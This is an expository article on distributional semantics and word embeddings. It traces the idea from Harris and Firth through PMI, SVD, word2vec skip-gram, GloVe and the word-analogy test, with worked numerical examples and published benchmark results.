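# Distributional semantics, word embeddings and language models' grasp of meaning

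## What do distributional semantics and "grasp of meaning" refer to?

Distributional semantics describes a word's meaning by the contexts in which people use it. Its practitioners gather a large body of text, record which words appear near each other, and treat words that appear in similar contexts as similar in meaning. Linguists did this by hand in the 1950s. Today's language models do something related on a much larger scale.

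A made-up word shows why the approach works at all. Suppose a reader meets *dorvel* in four sentences and nowhere else:

- She left the wet dorvel open in the hall to dry.
- A gust turned his dorvel inside out.
- Nobody had brought a dorvel, so we ran from the station to the car.
- He folded the dorvel and leaned on it like a cane.

Most readers will have settled on "umbrella" by about the second sentence, without a definition or a picture, because they have noticed that *dorvel* appears where *umbrella* usually does. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, use a real word, *ongchoi*, in example sentences with garlic, rice and salty sauces. Readers can correctly guess from these sentences that ongchoi is a leafy green only because they have already seen *spinach*, *chard* and *collard greens* in the same surroundings. The guess places the new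 word among words they know, so someone who knew none of those words would learn very little from it.

The distributional hypothesis generalizes from such cases. It holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar linguistic contexts, so context can serve as evidence of meaning. *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research* (Lenci, 2008) defines this as a matter of degree, with the similarity in meaning between two expressions being a function of the similarity between the contexts in which they can appear.

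### Where the idea came from

Histories of the field usually begin with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote in *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953, that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". He doubted that anyone could build a complete formal theory that defined every word, and he offered no procedure for measuring use.

In *Distributional Structure* (1954), the American linguist Zellig Harris defined an environment of a word as the other elements around it in an utterance, each in its position, and the word's distribution as the sum of all its environments. The main example compares *oculist*, *eye-doctor* and *lawyer*. If a native speaker is asked to replace *oculist* in "I've had my eyes examined by the same oculist for twenty years" with anything that comes to mind, *eye-doctor* is a likely answer and *lawyer* is not. Harris added that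 the version with *lawyer* might well be true of somebody, but what counts is how often such environments occur with each word. Harris concluded from cases like this that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution".

Harris wanted to describe the structure of a language without relying on meaning, and made limited claims about what a word's distribution reveals about its meaning. Harris wrote that a linguist can get only a rough idea of a word's more common neighbors and almost no idea of its rarer ones, and cannot fully define the word from them. The method measures differences between words, though even this has exceptions. In an earlier book, Harris observed that "bumped into a pole" can describe either a minor accident or a chance meeting with someone from Poland. Similar contexts are therefore imperfect evidence of similar meanings.

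The field's slogan comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Language Log's *Back to Bacon* (2024) points to an earlier form of the idea in the old legal maxim *noscitur a sociis*, under which judges read a doubtful word in the light of the words beside it. Firth and Harris held different theories, according to *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022), which went back to their original texts. Later authors tend to cite the two together as if they had held one theory. For Firth, the company of other words supplied just one "mode of meaning" among several. A full account also needed what he called the context of situation: who is taking part, what they say and do, which objects matter, and what effect the words have. Harris kept nearly all of that out of linguistics. Brunila and LaViolette conclude that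 modern practice follows his approach, even though it quotes Firth.

The idea of representing meaning as a position in space came from psychology, and at first it did not involve counting words in text. In *The Measurement of Meaning*, Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957) asked people to rate concepts such as FATHER on seven-step scales, including happy to sad, hard to soft and slow to fast. Each rating gives one coordinate of the concept's position in a "semantic space", and the distance between two concepts measures how much they differ in meaning. Many scales overlapped (people who rate something as fair also tend to rate it as kind and honest), so a few underlying dimensions could summarise much of the variation in the ratings.

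Computers later made it possible to derive such a space from text instead of questionnaires. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this happened first in information retrieval, the study of how to find documents that match a query, and then in cognitive science and computational linguistics around 1990. Theoretical linguists had turned to other approaches by then. Noam Chomsky and the generative grammarians looked for the rules in a speaker's mind and dismissed statistics from text as evidence, while formal semanticists studied how sentences relate to the world. The connection to the work of the 1950s is less direct than textbooks suggest. Brunila and LaViolette note that most of the vector papers of the 1990s did not cite Harris or Firth. Citations of both multiplied after 2013, when the program word2vec made it possible to learn good word vectors from very large texts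 with little computation.

### Is context evidence of meaning, or part of it?

People who accept the distributional hypothesis can mean quite different things by it. Lenci separates a weak reading from a strong one.

On the weak reading, meaning shapes how people combine words, and an analyst can infer the meaning from the combinations. The linguist Beth Levin, for instance, sorted English verbs into classes by the sentence patterns each verb allows, then looked for the shared element of meaning that would explain each class. Linguists can accept this reading whether they think meanings are concepts in the head or relations between words and things.

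The strong reading is a claim about minds, that contexts help to produce what a word means to someone as well as revealing it. The psychologists George Miller and Walter Charles argued in 1991 that people learn to use words by observing how others use them, and that through repeated encounters people form an abstract record of the kinds of context a word belongs in. Some experimental evidence supports this view. Lenci describes work by Onnis and colleagues on the verb *cause*, which English speakers use mostly for bad events such as damage or delays. In their experiments, this pattern affected what people expected as they processed a sentence.

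Such results show that distribution contributes to meaning, but not that it is all there is to meaning. Sahlgren (2008) makes the strongest claim, that distributional representations are full accounts of linguistic meaning given the approach's assumptions about what meaning is, and this conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions. Lenci is more cautious and suggests that the contribution of distribution varies by word. People probably cannot learn *dog* or *walk* properly without seeing dogs and walking, but they probably acquire *society* and *idea* mostly through language.

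The weak reading is enough for most practical purposes. A system that must infer from text what someone takes for granted needs text to be good evidence, which it can be whether or not meaning is itself textual.

### From text to numbers

A corpus is a collection of text for study, such as all of Wikipedia. A token is one occurrence of a word in a text, so "the cat saw the dog" has five tokens but four different words. Language models also split rarer words into pieces and treat each piece as a token. A context window is the text around a token that counts as its context, such as the four words on each side. Two words co-occur when one falls inside the other's window.

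Counting co-occurrences across a corpus gives each word a row of numbers. Jurafsky and Martin print these counts from Wikipedia:

| | near *pie* | near *data* | near *computer* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *cherry* | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| *digital* | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| *information* | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector, which is simply an ordered list of numbers. One can read it as the coordinates of a point, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors v and w is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

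cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. This sum is large when both words have high counts in the same columns. It is also large when either word is common, and dividing by the lengths of the two arrows, |v| and |w|, removes that effect. For counts, which are never negative, the result lies between 0 (no shared contexts) and 1 (the same proportions throughout). *Information* and *digital* score 0.996, although *information* has about twice the counts. *Information* and *cherry* score 0.018.

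Real systems use far more than three columns and improve on raw counts. Some reweight the counts with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words co-occur with how often they would by chance. Others, such as word2vec, learn shorter vectors through prediction. A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned so that words used in similar ways get similar lists.

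A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. The text itself supplies the correct next token, so this training needs no human labels. The first layer of a large language model is a table of token embeddings, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likens to the model's lexicon.

### What "meaning" can refer to

Whether a machine grasps meaning depends a good deal on what we call meaning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example in which someone says "The cat is sleeping" about a particular cat, Lola, on a November afternoon in 2025. We can add that the speaker is talking to a child who is about to practice the drums.

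A listener knows, among other things, how similar words are in sense. *Cat* is close to *kitten*, fairly close to *dog* and far from *agreement*, and cosine similarity measures this directly. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it picks out, here Lola. A vector that sums up millions of uses of *cat* holds no information about which animal is in the next room. Truth conditions are what the world would have to be like for the sentence to be true, in this case that Lola is asleep at the time. The speaker's intention is for the child to leave the drums alone.

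Distribution and truth conditions can vary independently. Replacing *water* with *H2O* doesn't change a sentence's truth conditions, but, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, *H2O* would be out of place in a hiking guide, so the two words have different distributions. Conversely, "The cat is sleeping" and "The dog is sleeping" fit into much the same conversations, yet one can be true while the other is false. The philosopher David Lewis held that "semantics with no treatment of truth-conditions is not semantics". He was criticizing theories that only translate sentences into other symbols, but Lenci observes that the criticism also applies to distributional accounts. The related grounding objection is that a system with only text has no connection between its words and anything outside language.

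The speaker's intention raises a different difficulty. In *Distributional Semantics and Linguistic Theory*, Boleda distinguishes expression meaning, an abstraction over all the uses of an expression, from speaker meaning. A vector computed over a whole corpus is clearly an abstraction over uses, like expression meaning. The warning about the drums is speaker meaning and belongs to one occasion, so a system must combine what the words generally contribute with the circumstances of that afternoon to recover it.

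"Grasp of meaning" is therefore best treated as several abilities, which a system can have to different degrees. A system might judge similarity of meaning as people do but be unable to tell which situations would make a sentence true. It might also do both and still fail to understand what a speaker is hinting at.

### What people leave unsaid

The hint about the drums is an example of an unstated expectation: something a speaker takes for granted, implies or requires without saying it.

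Shared background facts are facts that speakers assume everyone knows. A man who tells his wife "I put the soup in the freezer last night" expects her to know that it is now solid and that lunch will take longer. He would sound odd if he explained this. People have little reason to write such facts down, so any method that learns from what people write may not learn them.

Linguists use the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal content of the words and expects the hearer to work out. For example, someone asks a friend whether the new restaurant is good, and the friend answers, "The chairs are comfortable." The answer doesn't mention the food, so the hearer asks why the friend chose to mention chairs and concludes that the food was poor.

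Requests come with unstated requirements. A manager who asks an assistant to cut a letter to one page also expects the letter to keep the meeting date, and would be annoyed to get the same text back in tiny print. No list of such requirements could be complete, but a sensible assistant infers them from what the letter is for.

All three go beyond similarity of sense, and the last two depend heavily on what Firth called the context of situation. Text can still provide evidence about them, because people write about frozen soup thawing, novelists explain what their characters were hinting at, and customers complain when someone has followed their instructions too literally. Lenci describes the contexts in a corpus as an approximation to language use in the wider sense, which researchers adopted largely because text is easier to process than images or video. The question is which of these expectations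 a system can recover from patterns of word use, and which require something that the patterns do not contain.

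## How are word vectors computed from text?

Programs compute word vectors either by counting co-occurrences and compressing the table of counts, or by training a small model to predict a word's neighbors and keeping the numbers it learns for each word. The two approaches are closely related, although researchers treated them as rivals in the early 2010s. The most popular prediction method fits its vectors to nearly the same quantity that the older methods calculated directly from counts.

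### Counting and weighting

Counting produces a table like the one for *cherry*, *digital* and *information*, but with a row for every word and a column for every context word. Each co-occurrence is one word-context pair and adds one to the corresponding cell. The symbol #(w, c) stands for the number of pairs that join word w to context c, #(w) and #(c) for the number of pairs containing w and c respectively, and |D| for the total number of pairs.

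Raw counts make poor vectors. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) point out in *GloVe* that the counts can span eight or nine orders of magnitude, and that the most common words dominate any comparison. Two nouns will look alike because both often occur near *the* and *and*, as almost every noun does.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the count with what chance would produce:

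PMI(w, c) = log [ #(w, c) · |D| / (#(w) · #(c)) ]

Here and below, log is the natural logarithm. In an invented corpus of 10,000 pairs, *coffee* is the word in 200, *drink* is the context in 250, and 50 pairs have both. If the two were unrelated, we would expect 200 × 250 / 10,000 = 5 joint pairs. The actual number is ten times that, so the PMI is log 10, or 2.30. A context word as common as *drink* that appeared with *coffee* only once would have a PMI of log (1/5), or −1.61. One that never did would have a PMI of log 0, which is minus infinity.

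Most pairs of words never occur together in a corpus, so their PMI is negative infinity. The usual remedy is positive PMI (PPMI), which replaces every negative value with zero. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) offer an intuition for why this loses little information. People easily think of positive associations, such as *Canada* and *snow*, but find it much harder to think of negative ones, such as *Canada* and *desert*. Grammar is an exception, because verbs are alike in rarely following words like *the*, and PPMI discards that evidence.

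PMI also overrates rare words. Suppose a misspelled brand name occurs in only one pair in the corpus, and that pair is with *coffee*. The expected count is 200 × 1 / 10,000 = 0.02, so the PMI is log 50, or 3.91. This is well above the score for *drink*, even though it is based on a single chance co-occurrence.

### Compressing the table

A PPMI table is enormous. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary from English Wikipedia had 189,533 words, which makes about 36 billion cells, most of them zero. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard method from linear algebra for replacing such a table with a much smaller one. It rewrites the table M as a product of three:

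M = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U are directions at right angles to each other, as are the columns of V. Σ holds a singular value for each direction, which measures how much of the table's variation lies along it. Keeping only the d directions with the largest singular values approximates M with the smallest total squared error possible for d directions. Multiplying a word's row in the shortened U by the shortened Σ gives the word's new vector of d numbers.

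Compression can also bring out similarities that the original table doesn't show. The table below is small enough to work through by hand and uses invented PPMI values for three drinks and two context words. Its last two columns give the best approximation that uses a single direction.

| | *mug* | *cup* | *mug*, compressed | *cup*, compressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *coffee* | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
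| *tea* | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *cocoa* | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the original table, *coffee* and *tea* share no context, so their cosine similarity is 0. After compression it is 1, because *mug* and *cup* occur together in the row for *cocoa*, and a decomposition limited to one direction combines them into a single context. A real table covers thousands of words and is compressed to a few hundred directions, so its contexts are merged less completely.

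Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, built a theory of learning on this effect. Their method, latent semantic analysis, starts with a table of counts with words as rows and whole passages of text as columns, weights the counts, and uses SVD to reduce the table to around 300 dimensions. They wanted to explain how children learn words so quickly. An American seventh grader learns 10 to 15 new words a day, mostly by reading. Studies of reading suggest that children pick up about one word per 20 paragraphs, and the typical seventh grader reads fewer than 50 paragraphs a day, which should yield fewer than three words. Children therefore seem to improve their knowledge of words they did not encounter that day.

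Landauer and Dumais tested their vectors on 80 synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). Each question gives a word and asks which of four others is closest in meaning, and the program chose the one with the highest cosine similarity. It got about 64% right, close to the 64.5% average of applicants to US colleges from non-English-speaking countries. Landauer and Dumais had heard that the applicants' average was good enough for admission to many universities. The program also improved at about the same rate per paragraph of text as schoolchildren. Most of what it learned came from indirect inference, as with *mug* and *cup*, rather than from words appearing together.

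Landauer and Dumais offered a cautious reading of the test result, that usage statistics contain much of the information needed for a vocabulary test, and a radical one, that people learn through a similar mechanism. The result is good evidence for the cautious reading but much weaker evidence for the radical one because, as they observed, a model can solve the same problem as people, from the same data, in a different way.

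### Predicting the neighbors

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, computed word vectors with their skip-gram model, part of the word2vec program. The model starts by giving every word two vectors of random numbers, one for when it is the target word and one for when it is the context of another word. It then adjusts these vectors so that each word's vector gets better at predicting the word's neighbors, without building a table of co-occurrence counts.

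In its basic form the model computes the probability of context c given word w as

p(c | w) = exp(w · c) / Σ exp(w · c′)

where the sum in the denominator runs over every context word c′ in the vocabulary. With 100,000 to 10 million words, that is far too much arithmetic to repeat for every token of a large corpus. Negative sampling replaces it with an easier task, which is to tell real word-context pairs from made-up ones. For each real pair the program draws a few context words at random, and the loss to minimize is

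L = −log σ(w · c) − Σᵢ log σ(−w · nᵢ), for i from 1 to k

The symbols are as follows:

- w is the vector of the word, and c the context vector of the neighbor that the program actually found beside it. Both have d entries, often 300.
- w · c is their dot product, the same sum that forms the top of the cosine formula.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). It turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, here the model's probability that a pair is real.
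- n₁ to nₖ are the context vectors of the k randomly drawn words, the negative samples.

The first term is small when the model gives the real pair a high probability. Since σ(−x) equals 1 − σ(x), the other terms are small when the model gives the made-up pairs low probabilities.

After each pair, the program changes the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers L. It adds a small multiple of (1 − σ(w · c)) c to the word vector and subtracts the same multiple of σ(w · nᵢ) nᵢ for each negative sample. The vector of *coffee* moves toward the context vector of *drink* and away from those of random words, and it moves further when the model's prediction was worse. The vector of *tea* moves toward many of the same context vectors, so the two should intuitively end up close together, but Levy and Goldberg remarked in 2014 that they knew of no formal proof that the procedure brings similar words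 together. When training ends, most users keep the word vectors and discard the context vectors.

Mikolov and colleagues recommended 5 to 20 negative samples for small corpora and 2 to 5 for large ones. They drew the samples in proportion to each word's frequency raised to the power 3/4, which in their tests clearly beat both using unmodified frequency and giving all words equal chances. The power makes rare words somewhat more likely to be drawn, so a word 250 times as frequent as another is drawn only about 63 times as often. An optimized program for the method could process more than 100 billion words in a day on one machine.

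### What the dot product converges to

Nothing in the skip-gram loss mentions PMI. Levy and Goldberg showed that it is there anyway, and the argument needs only a little calculus.

Pick one word w and one context c, and ask how often the pair comes up in training. It comes up as a real pair R = #(w, c) times. It also comes up as a made-up pair. Each of the #(w) real pairs with w triggers k random draws, and if the program draws contexts in proportion to their frequency, each draw lands on c with probability #(c) / |D|. The expected number of made-up pairs is therefore

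N = k · #(w) · #(c) / |D|

Write x for the dot product w · c. The part of the total loss that depends on x is

−R log σ(x) − N log σ(−x)

The derivative of log σ(x) is σ(−x), and that of log σ(−x) is −σ(x). The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which happens when

R σ(−x) = N σ(x)

The ratio σ(x) / σ(−x) is equal to eˣ, so eˣ = R / N. Taking logarithms and putting in the values of R and N gives

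w · c = log [ #(w, c) · |D| / (#(w) · #(c)) ] − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

In the *coffee* and *drink* example, the PMI is log 10, so with k = 5 the ideal dot product is log 10 − log 5 = log 2, or 0.69. The logistic function turns 0.69 into 2/3, which is the probability a well-calibrated model should give that a pair of *coffee* and *drink* is real. The training data contain 50 real pairs of the two words. The program also makes 200 × 5 = 1,000 random draws for *coffee*, of which 2.5%, or 25, should be *drink*, so 50 of the 75 pairs are real.

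The 3/4 power changes the result only slightly, by replacing the context's share of the corpus with its smoothed share. The full softmax gives a slightly different result. Yang and Liu (2015) showed in *Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization* that its ideal dot product is the logarithm of #(w, c) / #(w), the share of the word's pairs that have this context, plus a constant that may differ from word to word. They were studying DeepWalk, a program that takes random walks from person to person in a social network and feeds them to skip-gram as if they were sentences. The same algebra applies to text, so the result depends on how often things occur together and not on anything specific to language.

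### When there are too few dimensions

The derivation assumes that each dot product can take its best value independently of the others. That requires vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table, and in practice they have far too few. With 189,533 words, as many contexts and 500 dimensions, the model has about 190 million adjustable numbers to fit 36 billion dot products. Changing the vector for *coffee* to improve its dot product with *drink* also changes its dot product with every other context.

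The model cannot fit every pair exactly, and the loss determines which pairs it fits best. A pair's influence depends on R and N, the number of times it comes up in training, so the vectors fit frequent pairs closely and allow larger errors on infrequent ones. SVD, by contrast, gives every cell the same weight, including the billions of zeros. Pairs that never occur have an ideal value of minus infinity, but this causes little difficulty for skip-gram, because a dot product of −5 already corresponds to a probability under 1% and going lower would hardly reduce the loss.

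Levy and Goldberg found that skip-gram with one negative sample missed the ideal value of its objective by 31% at 100 dimensions, 29% at 500 and 7% at 1,000, while the uncompressed PPMI table missed it by less than 0.0001%. This closer match did not give the table much better results. On a common test of word similarity, the best setting of the table had a correlation with human ratings of 0.69, against 0.67 for the best skip-gram vectors. On questions about word forms, such as *good* is to *best* as *smart* is to what, the table got 47% right and skip-gram 63%.

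Giving frequent word pairs more weight seems to be part of the explanation. In *Matrix Factorization using Window Sampling and Negative Sampling for Improved Word Representations*, Salle, Idiart and Villavicencio (2016) compressed the same PPMI table with SVD and with a procedure that borrowed skip-gram's sampling, which gives frequent pairs more weight. The weighted version did better on all nine similarity tests and all three analogy tests.

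Using fewer dimensions can also help, because the counts are noisy. Yin and Shen (2018), in *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding*, treat the measured table as a true table plus random error. The directions with large singular values stand out from the error, while those with small ones may be mostly error. Using too few dimensions discards real structure and using too many adds noise, so the best number lies in between. They also show that skip-gram and GloVe are fairly robust to having too many. They suspect that 300 is a popular choice largely because an early word2vec paper used it.

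### Fitting the counts directly

GloVe (Global Vectors) is a compromise between counting and prediction. Pennington and colleagues first count all the co-occurrences, then train vectors to reproduce the logarithms of the counts.

They start from ratios of probabilities. In a corpus of 6 billion tokens, *solid* is 8.9 times as likely to occur near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* is about 12 times as likely to occur near *steam*. For *water*, which goes with both, the ratio is 1.36, and for *fashion*, which goes with neither, 0.96. The ratios pick out the context words that distinguish ice from steam, which the separate probabilities do much less clearly. If the difference between two word vectors is to encode such a ratio, the dot product of a word and a context should equal the logarithm of their co-occurrence count, apart from a constant for each word and each context. GloVe therefore minimizes

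J = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · cⱼ + bᵢ + b′ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

Here Xᵢⱼ is the number of times context j occurs near word i, wᵢ and cⱼ are their vectors, and bᵢ and b′ⱼ are the two constants, which the program learns along with the vectors. The sum covers all pairs, and the function f sets the weight of each pair. It equals (X / 100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 for counts of 100 or more, so a pair that occurs once has about 3% of the weight of a pair that occurs 100 times. A pair that never occurs has zero weight.

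This also comes close to PMI. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015) point out in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* that if the two constants were log #(w) and log #(c), the dot product would have to equal PMI minus log |D|. GloVe can learn other constants, however. Unlike skip-gram, it also ignores pairs that never occur, so it does not push the vectors for those words apart.

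### Window, frequency and corpus

The window determines which neighboring words count as a word's context. In "She poured the hot coffee into a chipped mug", a window of two words on each side gives *coffee* the neighbors *the*, *hot*, *into* and *a*, which mostly indicate that it is a noun and that it can be hot. A window of four adds *poured* and *mug*, which give more information about the topic. Pennington and colleagues found that small windows worked better on questions about grammar, especially if they covered only the words to the left, and that large ones worked better on questions about meaning. Consistent with this, when Levy and colleagues widened skip-gram's window from 5 to 10 words on each side, its accuracy on grammatical analogies fell from 64.5% to 55.7%, but it barely changed on a set that was about half semantic.

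Programs also tend to give closer words more weight. With a window of five, word2vec in effect counts an adjacent word as a full occurrence and a word five places away as a fifth of one. GloVe counts a word three places away as a third of an occurrence.

Very frequent words are a problem because they occur near almost every other word. Mikolov and colleagues therefore randomly deleted tokens of common words before training. If a word makes up a fraction f of the corpus, each of its tokens is deleted with probability 1 − √(t / f), where t is a threshold, typically 0.00001. At that setting, a word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its tokens, and a word below the threshold loses none. In one comparison, this cut training time from 38 minutes to 14 with no loss of accuracy. Deleting tokens before forming the windows also makes the windows span more of the original text, because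 words from further away move into the gaps.

Rare words have the opposite problem of too little evidence, and PMI makes it worse. The 3/4 power from word2vec also helps here. Levy and colleagues applied it to the context counts in the PMI formula, which lowers the scores of rare contexts, and the PPMI table's accuracy on grammatical analogies rose from 44.3% to 53.5%. Of all the settings they tried, they thought only this one was safe to use without checking.

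A larger corpus usually helps, but the kind of text matters too. Pennington and colleagues found that accuracy on grammatical questions rose steadily with the size of the corpus. But on questions about meaning, vectors from 1.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia did better than vectors from 4.3 billion tokens of newswire. Many of those questions concern cities and countries, and Wikipedia has articles on most of those places.

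### Is prediction better than counting?

In 2014 Marco Baroni and colleagues compared word2vec with traditional count-based vectors on a range of tasks and found that word2vec did clearly better. If skip-gram approximates a PMI table, this result is odd, because both approaches use the same information. Levy and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the settings. Word2vec's designers had already tuned several of its settings, such as the 3/4 power and the number of negative samples, while the count-based vectors in the comparison had no equivalent.

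They therefore applied the settings to the older methods and trained 672 sets of vectors on the same 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each task, they used one half of the test data to choose the settings and the other half to measure performance. These are the results with a window of two words on each side. The first column shows the average correlation with human ratings over six similarity tests, and the other two show accuracy on analogies.

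| | Word similarity | Mixed analogies | Grammatical analogies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPMI table | 0.61 | 67.7% | 53.5% |
| PPMI with SVD | 0.63 | 59.1% | 46.8% |
| Skip-gram | 0.63 | 68.9% | 64.4% |
| GloVe | 0.57 | 66.6% | 59.1% |

SVD and skip-gram perform equally well on word similarity, and the plain PPMI table scores about one point below skip-gram on mixed analogies. The prediction methods have a clear lead only on grammatical analogies, perhaps because skip-gram gives more weight to frequent function words, or because clipping removes the negative associations that matter for grammar. Changing a single setting often made more difference than changing the method. For example, the textbook way of using SVD, which the 2014 comparison used, multiplies each direction by its full singular value. With the other settings at their defaults, this gave an average similarity score of 0.55,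 compared with 0.61 when using the square root or leaving the singular values out.

Tuning explains much, but not all, of the apparent advantage of prediction. It may also explain conflicting results from comparisons of the prediction methods. Pennington and colleagues reported that GloVe beat skip-gram with the same corpus, window and training time. Levy and colleagues, who tuned both, found that skip-gram did better on every task, though on one only barely.

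Later work has found that older methods remain competitive. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (Qi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2024) applied correspondence analysis, a decades-old statistical technique that also relies on SVD, to the square roots or fourth roots of co-occurrence counts. Taking roots reduces the influence of extreme values. On word similarity, the resulting vectors did slightly better overall than those from GloVe, skip-gram and PPMI with SVD, and were competitive with those from BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. However, that comparison concerns single words, and BERT's main strength is handling words in context.

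Skip-gram was also more practical to train on a large corpus. When Levy and colleagues moved to a corpus of 10.5 billion words, the count-based methods needed too much memory to run efficiently, and GloVe took several days per run, compared with half a day for skip-gram.

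## Why do directions in vector space match relations between words?

Subtracting the word2vec vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives a vector near the one for *queen*. The difference between two words' vectors is called an offset. Skip-gram training optimizes only the prediction of neighboring words, yet the offset from *man* to *woman* is roughly parallel to the offset from *king* to *queen*, so the four words sit near the corners of a parallelogram. The offset from *walk* to *walked* is likewise similar to the offset from *jump* to *jumped*.

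Many researchers now expect neural networks in general to represent concepts as directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, changing a concept such as gender moves a vector along that concept's direction, whatever else the vector represents. Word vectors are the simplest case for studying how well the hypothesis holds, and why.

### The analogy test

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), the paper that introduced word2vec, turned the observation into a test of 19,544 questions of the form "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to what?" The questions cover 14 relations. Each relation has a list of word pairs compiled by hand, and each question combines two pairs from the same list. A list of 68 large American cities and their states, for example, yielded about 2,500 questions.

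For a question "a is to a\* as b is to what?", the program answers with the word x that maximizes

cos(x, b − a + a\*), where x is not a, a\* or b

Only the exact expected word counts as correct, so a synonym is an error.

The questions are spread unevenly across relations. Capital cities account for 5,030 of them, and pairs such as *king* and *queen* for 506. *SubGram* (2018) points out that the 10,675 questions classed as syntactic come from only 313 distinct word pairs. A single accuracy figure for the whole test therefore depends heavily on how well a model handles geography and a few hundred inflected words.

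### What happens without the exclusion rule

The method hardly works without the condition at the end of the formula. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed it and let the program return any word. The nearest word was then b in 93% of cases and a\* in another 5%. For example, *king* minus *man* plus *woman* is usually closest to *king*. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated the exercise with Google's widely used vectors trained on news text, and accuracy fell from 74% to 21%.

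A little algebra shows how parallel the offsets would have to be. Suppose all vectors have length 1. *Queen* beats *king* as the answer only if

(queen − king) · (woman − man) > ½ |queen − king|²

If the two offsets are equally long, the angle between them must be under 60 degrees (a cosine above 0.5). Most real offsets don't meet this condition. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) attributes this to offsets that differ too much in direction, and rules out insufficient length alone as the cause.

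The exclusion rule is fair, since a person answering the question would also rule out *king*, but it lets a program score well for reasons other than the offset. The plural of a noun is often the nearest word to its singular, and Linzen found that returning the nearest neighbor of b, with no offset, got 70% of the plural questions right. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still got 45%. If the offsets were consistent, reversing the questions would make no difference, but accuracy on American cities and states fell from 69% to 17%.

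Still, the offset does contribute to accuracy. With a window of five words, the standard method averaged 60% across the relations, against 24% for choosing the nearest neighbor of b and 31% for a method that used a\* and b but ignored a. The standard method scored lowest with a window of two words, at 53%, but its lead over both shortcuts was larger there, around 40 points, so that space gave the best evidence of consistent offsets.

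The rule has also misled people about social bias. In a much-repeated example, word vectors complete "*man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to" with *homemaker*. Nissim and colleagues showed that the rule prevented the program from returning *computer programmer*, and that the program does return it when the rule is removed. They object to using a test that excludes the unbiased answer, but they accept that word vectors contain human biases, for which other methods give better evidence.

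So word vectors encode relations as directions, but only weakly, as Fournier and Dunbar (2021) also say in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*. A good theory should explain why the offsets line up at all and why they line up so imperfectly.

### The patterns that word vectors keep

Skip-gram has too few dimensions to reproduce the PMI table exactly, and for a long time nobody knew which approximation to the table it ends up with. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a close relative of word2vec. They replaced the loss with a simpler function that nearly equals it when the vectors are short, gave each word one vector instead of two, and chose weights that play down frequent pairs. The simplified loss is, up to constants, the squared error

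Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ − M\*ᵢⱼ)²

summed over all pairs of words i and j, with the target

M\*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the proportion of all co-occurring pairs that consist of words i and j, and Pᵢ is the proportion that word i accounts for. PᵢPⱼ is therefore the proportion expected by chance. M\* is the difference between Pᵢⱼ and PᵢPⱼ, divided by their average.

M\* and PMI are almost equal for pairs that occur about as often as chance predicts, but they differ more at the extremes. A pair that occurs 1.5 times as often as expected has an M\* of 0.40 and a PMI of 0.41. *Coffee* and *drink*, which occur together at ten times the chance rate in the earlier invented corpus, have an M\* of 1.64 and a PMI of 2.30. A pair that never occurs has an M\* of −2 instead of a PMI of minus infinity, which removes the main nuisance of the PMI table.

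The best vectors come from the eigenvectors of M\*. An eigenvector φ of this table is a pattern that assigns a score to every word in the vocabulary, and its eigenvalue λ measures how strongly the pattern is present. Adding up λφ(i)φ(j) over all the patterns gives back M\*ᵢⱼ exactly. A model with d dimensions keeps the d patterns with the largest eigenvalues, and, up to a rotation of the whole space, coordinate μ of word i is

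wᵢ(μ) = √λ_μ φ_μ(i)

The model learns the patterns one after another, strongest first. When it was trained on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the first three patterns it learned corresponded to biography, government and geography.

This theory describes an approximation to word2vec, so its value depends on how close the approximation is. On the analogy test, scored in the usual way, word2vec got 68.0% and vectors calculated directly from M\* got 66.3%. Vectors from the PPMI table got 50.6%, and those from the raw PMI table only 8.4%. The patterns also closely matched those in word2vec's own vectors. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) derives a similar result for models trained to predict the next token, in which concepts again emerge as the main patterns in the training statistics.

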